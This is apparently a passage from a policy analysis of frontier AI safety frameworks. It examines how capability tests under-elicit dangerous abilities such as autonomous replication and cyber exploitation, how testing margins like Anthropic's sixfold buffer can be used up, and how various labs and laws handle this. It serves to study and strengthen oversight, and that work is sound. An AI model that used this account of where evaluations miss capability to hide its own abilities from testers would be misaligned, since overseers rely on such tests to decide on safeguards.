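The developer, or a group with an open model, would start by defining full effort, including the reference actor, the post-training methods the team may use, and how much computing and expert time it gets. METR (2024) designed its example evaluation protocol for a small team with a budget of a few million dollars. Full effort on a dozen frontier checkpoints could therefore easily cost tens of millions, so it would make sense to try the design on a small open model first.

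The study would then go as follows:

1. Run the cheap test on every saved checkpoint, say 40 of them.
2. Divide the run into phases wherever the data mixture or the learning-rate schedule changes, and choose checkpoints at random within each phase, 12 in all.
3. Divide the tasks into a development set, which the elicitation team can use freely, and a held-out set that it never sees.
4. Ask people using each estimation method to record a predicted full-effort score and a 95% interval for every chosen checkpoint. Include a simple rule, such as adding the average gap from earlier models, for comparison.
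5. Carry out full-effort elicitation on each checkpoint. The team shouldn't know the predictions or the cheap scores.
6. Measure both the cheap and the full-effort versions on the held-out tasks, then compare the gaps with the predictions.

Choosing checkpoints at random matters because developers would otherwise be likely to pick ones that look impressive. Some of those will have had lucky scores on the cheap tests, which would make the gap look too small. The team should also work on the checkpoints in random order, because it will get better with practice. If it worked through the run from start to finish, its growing skill would make the gap seem to widen during training. Giving two or three checkpoints to a second team as well would show how much the result depends on who does the work.

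The analysis should report each method's average error and how often its prediction was too low, because underestimates delay an alarm. Twelve checkpoints would be enough to expose a bad method, but showing that a method is reliable would take more. If all 12 results fell inside their 95% intervals, and the cases were independent, the true coverage could still be as low as 78%. Showing with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95% would take 59 successes in a row.

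Checkpoints from one training run aren't fully independent, because they share an architecture, a post-training recipe and much of their data. Studying one run could show how the gap changes during that run, but it would provide little more than a single data point for predicting the gap in the next run. Developers would need to study several runs, perhaps with fewer checkpoints from each, and pool the results.

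## What margins do developers and regulators require?

If a test can miss capability, a developer needs to leave a margin by acting before the test score reaches the level it considers dangerous. Developers publish policies called frontier safety frameworks, which link the results of dangerous-capability tests to stronger safeguards and explain how early the developer will act. Anthropic's first framework gave the margin as a number. Later frameworks, including Anthropic's own, mostly describe it in words.

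### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, September 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and put Claude 2, the company's model at the time, at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to ASL-3 before the necessary safeguards were ready.

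The company designed its tests to trigger below the level it feared, and aimed for a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute. It would run the tests after every fourfold increase, including during a training run.

Suppose a test triggers at 1 unit of effective compute and the model becomes dangerous at 6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a checkpoint at 0.99 units, so the test doesn't quite trigger. The next test is due at four times that, or 3.96 units. That test triggers, but effective compute can then grow by a factor of only about 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous. This remaining margin had to cover any training that continued during the tests and any capability the tests had missed.

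Anthropic also promised to test every three months, regardless of changes in effective compute, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The policy suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as test loss, which a better scaffold doesn't change.

Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 separately allowed for people improving a model. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could do something dangerous immediately, or after extra post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. This work included the best fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompting Anthropic knew of at the time. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have to consider what such work could achieve for less than $1 million. The definition applied at every stage of training, so a base model could be at ASL-3 before anyone had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic thought a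 thief could almost certainly remove the refusals for less than 1% of the training cost.

In the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that partly trained models might do badly on tests because slow or expensive fine-tuning stages had not happened yet, or because performance might not rise steadily with compute during a run. It promised to fine-tune these checkpoints before testing them, and relied on this and the buffer together to keep a model from passing the ASL-3 threshold unnoticed. It expected to improve the procedure later, for example by adjusting the difficulty of the tasks. It said it might do full fine-tuning even for mid-run tests at higher safety levels, but did not commit to this.

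Anthropic could begin with simple multiple-choice questions about a risk, and needed to run a more demanding evaluation only if the model did well on them.

If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious, which it defined as creating a buffer of more than sixfold. If it found that it had under-elicited a released model that could pass the tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually spare it from withdrawing the model altogether. For higher safety levels, it suggested testing at every doubling of effective compute, or using a larger buffer to allow for progress in post-training and elicitation.

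### A case for safety instead of a number

In version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure because it had concluded that it couldn't confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the time limit for a new comprehensive assessment from three months to six. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

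Suppose the company finished a comprehensive assessment on 1 January and effective compute had tripled by June. A new assessment wouldn't be due until July. The policy said testing and the resulting decision should ideally take about a month, so the decision might come in August, seven months after the previous assessment.

Version 2.0 also changed the assessment by requiring Anthropic to make a case that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible post-training, meaning methods that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or a large amount of custom infrastructure. This left some headroom in case someone modified the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products or stole it in the months after the test. Anthropic admitted that such future effects were very difficult to estimate.

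Anthropic required testers to put in enough effort that their results could be extrapolated to realistic attackers. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get past refusals, so they tested versions of the model without the safety training that could hide an ability. They also had to consider what attackers could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, testers would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. The assessment also had to include informal forecasts of how much scores would rise, through further training and better elicitation, before the next comprehensive round. Anthropic kept these requirements in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025.

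Under version 1.0, a model stayed at its existing safety level until a test triggered a higher one. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. Uncertainty about elicitation could therefore lead to stronger safeguards even without a dangerous test result.

Some specific margins remained. If a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. For AI research, version 2.2 used an easier milestone as an early warning. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic took that as sufficient evidence that it couldn't do the work of an entry-level researcher.

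Another clause had no buffer. If Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security than it could yet provide, it would pause any pretraining run whose capabilities matched that model's, which it defined as having at least 1x the model's effective compute.

### Risk reports and expected capabilities

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, effective from July, has no numerical buffer or compute interval for tests. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with evidence about its models' capabilities and its reasons for believing that the benefits justify the risks. Each report must also discuss whether the company thinks it has crossed any of the policy's thresholds.

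Each report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Both duties apply only to models Anthropic has deployed, publicly or internally, so a checkpoint that is still in training and not in use doesn't need a Risk Report.

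The main text of version 3.4 no longer requires elicitation to match what realistic attackers could do. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but doesn't specify how much. It says it can't yet give highly specific details about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

One threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates research, can be met before a model has that capability. It is met, for example, if Anthropic observes *or expects* AI progress at double the usual rate, plausibly because of automation. Double means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

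On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

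METR, an outside reviewer, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and to extensive other non-public data.

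### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, also used a factor of six, but for the interval between tests. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned early warning tests that would leave an adequate buffer before a model reached a "critical capability level", the point at which it might pose severe risks without stronger safeguards. The company gave no figure for that buffer.

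The second version, from February 2025, dropped the fixed intervals. Google DeepMind gave each set of early warning tests an alert threshold, meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round. If progress made the buffer inadequate, the company could test more often or adjust the threshold. Testers would also try to give the model suitable scaffolding and other aids, so that results reflected the systems people were likely to build with it. The third version, from September 2025, kept the early warning approach.

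OpenAI started with the shortest interval of the three companies. Its first *Preparedness Framework*, a trial version from December 2023, called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI instead listed the kinds of system that needed testing, such as new frontier models and updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. Repeatable automated tests often came first, and experts could then investigate more deeply. OpenAI said its tests should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, which meant using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refused. This standard covers how much effort testers should make, but it doesn't add a margin for capability they still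 miss.

### The frameworks compared

Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025: Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. None set a buffer in effective compute. The table compares them with the first three companies' policies.

| Framework | When tests are due | Margin below the danger level | Elicitation effort |
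|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute and every 3 months | 6x in effective compute | Close to the company's best methods |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | At 4x, or after 6 months of improved methods | A case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | No number | No set amount |
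| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6x, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | An "adequate" buffer | No set amount |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Regularly | An alert threshold to cover the time until the next round | Suitable scaffolding and other aids |
| OpenAI, 2023 | At every increase of more than 2x | No number | Aims at the worst known case |
| OpenAI, 2025 | For new frontier models and large updates | No number | What the relevant adversary could extract |
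| Meta, 2025 | No fixed compute interval | No number | Allows for tools and scaffolds that attackers might use |
| Microsoft, 2025 | During and after pretraining, and before deployment | No number | Extrapolates to the resources of relevant attackers |
| Amazon, 2025 | During training, before deployment and before major updates | No number | Aims to find the outer limits of the model's capability |
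| xAI, 2025 | No fixed compute interval | No number | No set amount |

Of these four approaches, Microsoft's is the closest to quick testing followed by full-effort elicitation. Microsoft uses a quick assessment of leading indicators to decide whether a model needs a deeper one, in which testers may fine-tune the model for the capability in question and give it whatever tools help most. A model that does badly on the quick assessment because of poor elicitation might therefore never get the deeper one.

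xAI's numerical thresholds mostly concern a model's behaviour. One of them requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That measures how well safeguards work, not what the model could do without them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) addresses under-elicitation more explicitly than any of these company frameworks. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

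Companies that sign the code must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin when they apply that limit. The margin must allow for uncertainty in their assessments (the code's example is under-elicitation), capability gains after the assessment, and the possibility that safeguards fail. The code requires an appropriate margin but gives no figure, so each company chooses the size and has to justify it.

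The code separately requires testers to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and at least match the elicitation that people who might misuse the model could realistically achieve. During development, companies also run lighter tests at trigger points of their own choosing, which they can define by training compute, elapsed time or stage of development. Cheap tests of checkpoints fit this provision, and the safety margin applies later, when the company judges whether the risk is acceptable.

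American state laws have focused more on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law doesn't prescribe a safety margin, a test interval or an amount of elicitation, but a developer that puts a margin in its published framework must keep to it. Anthropic addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't describe all of its legal duties.

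The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 came closer to addressing elicitation. Developers would have had to describe how they tested whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. This would have covered capability beyond the model's current test score, but it set no margin. The governor signed the bill in December after agreeing with the legislature to replace much of it with text closer to California's.

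### What developers report about checkpoints

Anthropic had difficulty applying the sixfold buffer. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes a review of its first year under version 1.0. The company had finished its most recent tests three days late, and says the extra time improved elicitation. Some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions because it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish a sixfold buffer. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

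The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, is unusually specific about the six versions Anthropic tested: an early one with minimal fine-tuning, two trained to be helpful but not to refuse, two candidates for release, and the released model. Different versions did best in different domains, so testing only the last would have missed some of the highest scores. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-2 but thought there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 of its policy required this kind of forecast. The forecast doesn't include a distance in effective compute.

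Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Both companies left a margin for error by upgrading their safeguards while the test results were still ambiguous.

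In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The margin was a few months. The company considered the alert threshold passed because it thought a revised model might reach the critical level within that time. It responded by speeding up its work on safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6, even though its policy required one only for models that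 had crossed the threshold.

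## Does the evidence support those margins?

A margin is wide enough only if it covers the capability a test misses plus whatever the model gains before the next test. None of the studies described so far measured both for the same frontier training run. Their results can still show how large an error each kind of margin could cover.

### What is left of a sixfold buffer

With a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's sixfold buffer could shrink to 1.5-fold by the time a test set off the alarm. Training that continues during the tests can use up even that. For example, if a run at a steady pace reaches this test after two months and continues through a month of testing, effective compute grows by half in that month, which is the whole remaining margin.

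Whatever is left of the margin has to cover underelicitation. Suppose the alarm level is 1 unit of effective compute and the danger level is 6. If a test misses capability worth a g-fold increase in training compute, the model can't trigger the alarm until it reaches g units. With unlucky timing, the next test won't come until almost 4g units. The scheme works in every case only if g is 1.5 or less. With a fivefold shortfall, the alarm could come as late as 20 units, more than three times the danger level.

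The timing of the tests won't always be unlucky, so the table gives the chance that a model has already passed the danger level when the alarm goes off. It assumes that tests take no time and fall at random points on a logarithmic scale of compute.

| Capability missed, in training compute | Tests at every 4x | Tests at every 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0% | 0% |
| 2-fold | 21% | 0% |
| 3-fold | 50% | 0% |
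| 4-fold | 71% | 42% |
| 5-fold | 87% | 74% |
| More than 6-fold | 100% | 100% |

Testing at every doubling, which Anthropic suggested for higher safety levels, helps a lot when the shortfall is two- or threefold, but testing more often doesn't help once the shortfall is larger than the buffer.

In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, most elicitation techniques had gains of more than fivefold, and some of more than 20-fold. These gains don't by themselves show that a sixfold buffer is too small, because the survey compared each technique with a weak baseline. Its figure for agents, for example, comes from comparing an elaborate agent called LATS with basic few-shot prompting. Anthropic's policy called for tests "close to our best capabilities elicitation techniques", and the results of a test that uses a technique already include its gain.

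This reply depends on how good the testing was. Anthropic later admitted that it had run some of its tests without step-by-step reasoning or without choosing among several answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning at more than ninefold on many benchmarks, and the gain from having a trained verifier pick the best of 100 solutions at more than 26-fold on a mathematics benchmark. If these gains were as large on Anthropic's tests, either omission would have used up the whole buffer. The gains may have been smaller, since researchers usually demonstrate a technique where it works well.

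The reply is also weaker for checkpoints. Anthropic promised to fine-tune them before testing but not to fully post-train them, so its mid-run tests didn't necessarily use methods close to its best. Nobody has worked out how much additional training compute would give the same gain as the missing post-training.

### Anthropic's reason for dropping the number

When Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer in October 2024, it said the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict confidently the precise buffer a model needs, though it hoped to make such predictions one day. It also said that specific testing methods can become outdated as research advances.

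The evidence mostly supports these margins. The gain from a technique depends on the model, the task and the other techniques in use. Even on simple benchmarks, the best forecasts by Snell and colleagues extended only to models trained with 1.9 to 4.3 times as much compute, less than the sixfold increase Anthropic wanted to cover.

But uncertainty about the right number isn't much of an argument for having none. A developer that can't tell whether it needs a threefold or a 30-fold buffer could choose 30. A member of SaferAI complained that the new policy asked the public to trust the company instead of giving it commitments it could verify. (The old policy wasn't as precise as this complaint implies, because it described its own test tasks as placeholders.)

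A 30-fold buffer would probably interrupt training often. Under the 2023 policy, even an alarm that turned out to be too cautious could pause training until Anthropic had written new tests and updated the policy. If the buffer was too small and a model passed the danger level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Deleting them could mean losing the entire run, and would not help if someone had already stolen a copy.

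### How much post-training does 1% buy?

The 2023 policy allowed for extra post-training of up to 1% of a model's training cost, which was generous at the time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's post-training used about 0.31% as much compute as the original training, so a 1% budget would have been enough to run the whole process three times.

Post-training has since grown. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift towards applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to an existing pretrained model. It is hard to establish what share of compute this now takes, because frontier developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute and Epoch AI calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin.

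Small experiments and theory give some idea of what share of compute might go to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different splits of fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning to find the best one. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. This trend may not continue. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the same problem, the best share first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

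*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Digital Applied, reports second-hand that the software company Cursor disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. The post concludes that the same is now true at frontier labs in general, but one coding model can't establish that.

| Post-training's share of training compute | What a 1% budget would buy |
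|---|---|
| 0.31% (InstructGPT) | The whole recipe, three times |
| 5% (small model, low budget) | A fifth of the reinforcement learning |
| 32% (small model, higher budget) | 3% of it |
| Over 50% (Composer 1.5, as reported) | Less than 2% of it |

These are shares of compute, but the policy referred to cost. Reinforcement learning tends to use hardware less efficiently than pretraining, so its share of the cost is larger than its share of the compute. If it were half as efficient, 32% of the compute would be about 48% of the cost.

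It also isn't clear what the 1% should be a percentage of. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. One per cent of the spending on final runs is $5 million, while 1% of all R&D compute spending is $50 million. Neither figure includes the cost of the practice tasks, called environments, that developers buy or build for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these in a year.

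So 1% probably no longer covers full post-training of a checkpoint. It may still be a reasonable guess at what a thief would spend, because fine-tuning stolen weights on a stronger model's solutions is much cheaper than repeating the developer's work. Epoch AI also thinks that reinforcement learning has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, so 1% may cover more of last year's post-training than the table suggests. But the developer will put the checkpoint through full post-training, and a test capped at 1% can't show how dangerous the resulting model will be.

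Raising the cap to cover that would take a lot of compute. If reinforcement learning took 32% of a run's compute, repeating it on ten checkpoints would take more than three times the compute of the whole run. A developer could feasibly do this for one or two checkpoints and would have to estimate the rest.

### Three months or six?

Calendar rules exist because models can improve without more pretraining. According to SemiAnalysis, which covers the AI and chip industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone. If so, a trigger based only on pretraining compute would not have required any tests in that time. A three-month rule would have required six rounds of tests, and a six-month rule would have required three.

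Whether three or six months is short enough depends on how fast capability grows. The table uses the example in Anthropic's current policy, in which effective compute grows ninefold a year at the normal rate of progress and 81-fold a year at double that rate.

| Growth in a year | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 81-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |

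At the slower rate, a six-month gap between tests would still leave a twofold margin within the old sixfold buffer. At the faster rate, the model would exceed the buffer before the next test, even if the tests missed nothing. The faster rate is no longer far-fetched, because expecting progress to double is one way to meet the research-automation threshold that Anthropic said in November 2026 it had met.

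Elicitation methods improve over the same months. The SaferAI project's central guess is a tenfold gain per year, or about 3.2-fold in six months. Its wider range is 4-fold to 40-fold per year, or 2-fold to 6.3-fold in six months.

Yearly averages also hide faster growth within a run. A four-month run that uses compute at a steady rate quadruples its cumulative compute in the last three months. A change in the training data, as in ZGCM-1's mid-training, can cause a sudden jump in capability that a calendar rule would miss.

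Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because frequent testing had left too little time for thorough testing. At ninefold yearly growth, waiting another three months lets the model grow by a further factor of 1.7. The longer interval is safer if the extra time lets testers reduce the capability they miss by more than that factor, for example from threefold to 1.5-fold. At 81-fold yearly growth, they would have to reduce it by more than a factor of three. Three more months of elicitation work might achieve that for a poorly tested model, but probably not for one that experts have already worked on.

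### Distance from the threshold

A developer can also argue that its model is so far from dangerous that even a bad test wouldn't matter. This was essentially Anthropic's defence of its tests in 2024. An outside critic didn't believe the company's statement that the risk of substantial underelicitation was low, because some of its tests had lacked basic techniques.

A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the policy update, then clarified that there had been significant underelicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. The critic had already said he thought the risk of crossing was low, so the two agreed about the danger, but the company's original statement was misleading about the quality of the tests.

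*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example of how much a test can miss. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of memory error) in the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several attempts. The gap between 5% and 71% is 3.8 in log-odds.

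The table shows how low the score on a cheap test must be, for gaps of different sizes, if a developer considers a full-effort score of 50% dangerous.

| Gap in log-odds | Where a gap of this size occurred | Cheap score must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | ZGCM-1 on coding, short fine-tune to release | 23% |
| 2.45 | GPT-4 on METR's tasks, base model to best agent | 8% |
| 3.8 | GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, first scaffold to Naptime | 2% |

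A score of 5% would be reassuring if the gap were like either of the first two, but not if it were like the third. The developer also has to allow for progress before the next test. The argument is hard to use below about 2%, because on a test of 100 tasks it depends on one or two successes. A base model can also score zero just because it can't operate the scaffold. Distance is therefore most convincing when a model tries a task competently and still fails, or when it also fails much easier versions of the task.

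Anthropic's teams informally estimated the chance that Claude 3 Opus would pass the company's warning lines after three more months of elicitation work, with no further pretraining. They put it at about 30% for autonomous replication, 30% for at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks. The warning lines were supposed to sit a sixfold increase in effective compute below the danger levels.

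Someone asked how high such a probability would have to be before Anthropic treated a line as already crossed. One contributor to the estimates thought it was reasonable to keep going almost regardless of the probability. He argued that the warning lines were already a buffer and that making a pause depend on forecasts would distort the forecasts. He also warned against reading much confidence into the 30%, since the lines might change before the next round.

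His worry about distortion is reasonable, because people may lower their forecast if a high one would stop their own project. But a forecast that can't change any decision provides no margin. By his argument, all the protection came from the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic later abandoned.

A developer that overestimates the distance may leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, while one that underestimates it mainly runs a thorough test it could have skipped. Developers should therefore be quick to run the thorough test when the distance is in doubt.

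### Safeguards when danger can't be ruled out

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic stopped relying on distance from the capability threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Under this kind of rule, doubts about elicitation can be enough to trigger safeguards, but a developer that doesn't recognise its test was poor can still rule out a danger that exists.

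"Can't rule out" also leaves open how likely the danger must be. One way to set the level is to adopt safeguards when

p > C / L

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, C is the cost of the safeguards and L is the loss they would prevent if it is. If the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a loss of $5 billion, the developer should adopt them at any probability above 1%. An elicitation gap that raises p from 0.5% to 3% would change the decision, even though both numbers are small.

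Unnecessary safeguards have real drawbacks. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers that screen conversations, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, bug bounties and tighter security. Anthropic expected that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees. Some legitimate biologists will also find the model less useful. But adopting measures like these when unsure whether they're needed seems right, because a company can relax them later but can't recover stolen weights or undo an attack.

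The case is weaker when the only adequate response is to stop training. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That argument is serious, but a company could use it against almost any burdensome margin. The precautionary rule also becomes less informative as models improve and danger gets harder to rule out, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6. If a developer can never rule danger out, every new model gets the same safeguards and the tests no longer affect the decision.

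Acting early protects people only as well as the safeguards work. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing, perhaps rightly, that the relevant threats didn't warrant protection against them. Safeguards adopted at release also can't protect a checkpoint that someone stole months earlier, so a developer who wants this margin for checkpoints has to secure the weights before the run reaches the doubtful range.

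### Stating the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. When testing an existing model, developers mainly assume that they have considered every relevant threat, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Forecasting what the next model can do also requires assuming that warning signs will appear before the danger does, and that the gap in compute between the two will be large enough for a scheduled test to fall inside it.

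They think a developer might be able to justify adequate elicitation when the threat is human misuse, because testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning access and versions of the model without safety training. They see no current way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, where the system's full capability matters. They also don't think anyone can robustly justify the compute gap, because no method can predict its size or even show that it exists.

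Compute buffers are especially vulnerable to their argument that a better elicitation method could improve performance on the warning tasks and the dangerous tasks at the same time. A scaffold like Naptime's might take a model past both levels as soon as someone invents it, no matter how much training compute separates the two levels.

They argue that development should stop if the developer can't adequately justify its assumptions, and they acknowledge that many of those assumptions can't be justified well today. Read strictly, this would require frontier development to halt now. A halt would be justified if the danger is as great and as hard to detect as they fear. Otherwise, society would lose the benefits of better models with no gain in safety, and any developers outside the regulator's reach would move ahead.

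A milder version would require publication and review without an automatic halt. It would take few resources, but reviewers might give false reassurance by accepting weak justifications. They might accept "scores had levelled off", for example, even though that applies only to the method the testers used. An assumption would be more useful if later results could disprove it. A developer could state that a short fine-tune comes within 1.2 log-odds of full post-training on its hacking tests, say how many earlier models this is based on, and publish the actual gap after release.

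Outside reviewers also need enough access to check such claims. In the discussion of the 2024 policy, an Anthropic employee said he knew of no third party that could then audit the company's compliance. Someone from METR replied that audits were limited more by developers' willingness to share access and information than by METR's capacity or expertise. By 2026, METR was reviewing a private version of an Anthropic Risk Report. The company's current policy requires outside review in only two cases. The first is when a report covers models past the research-automation threshold and its public version omits important information. The second is when the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review.
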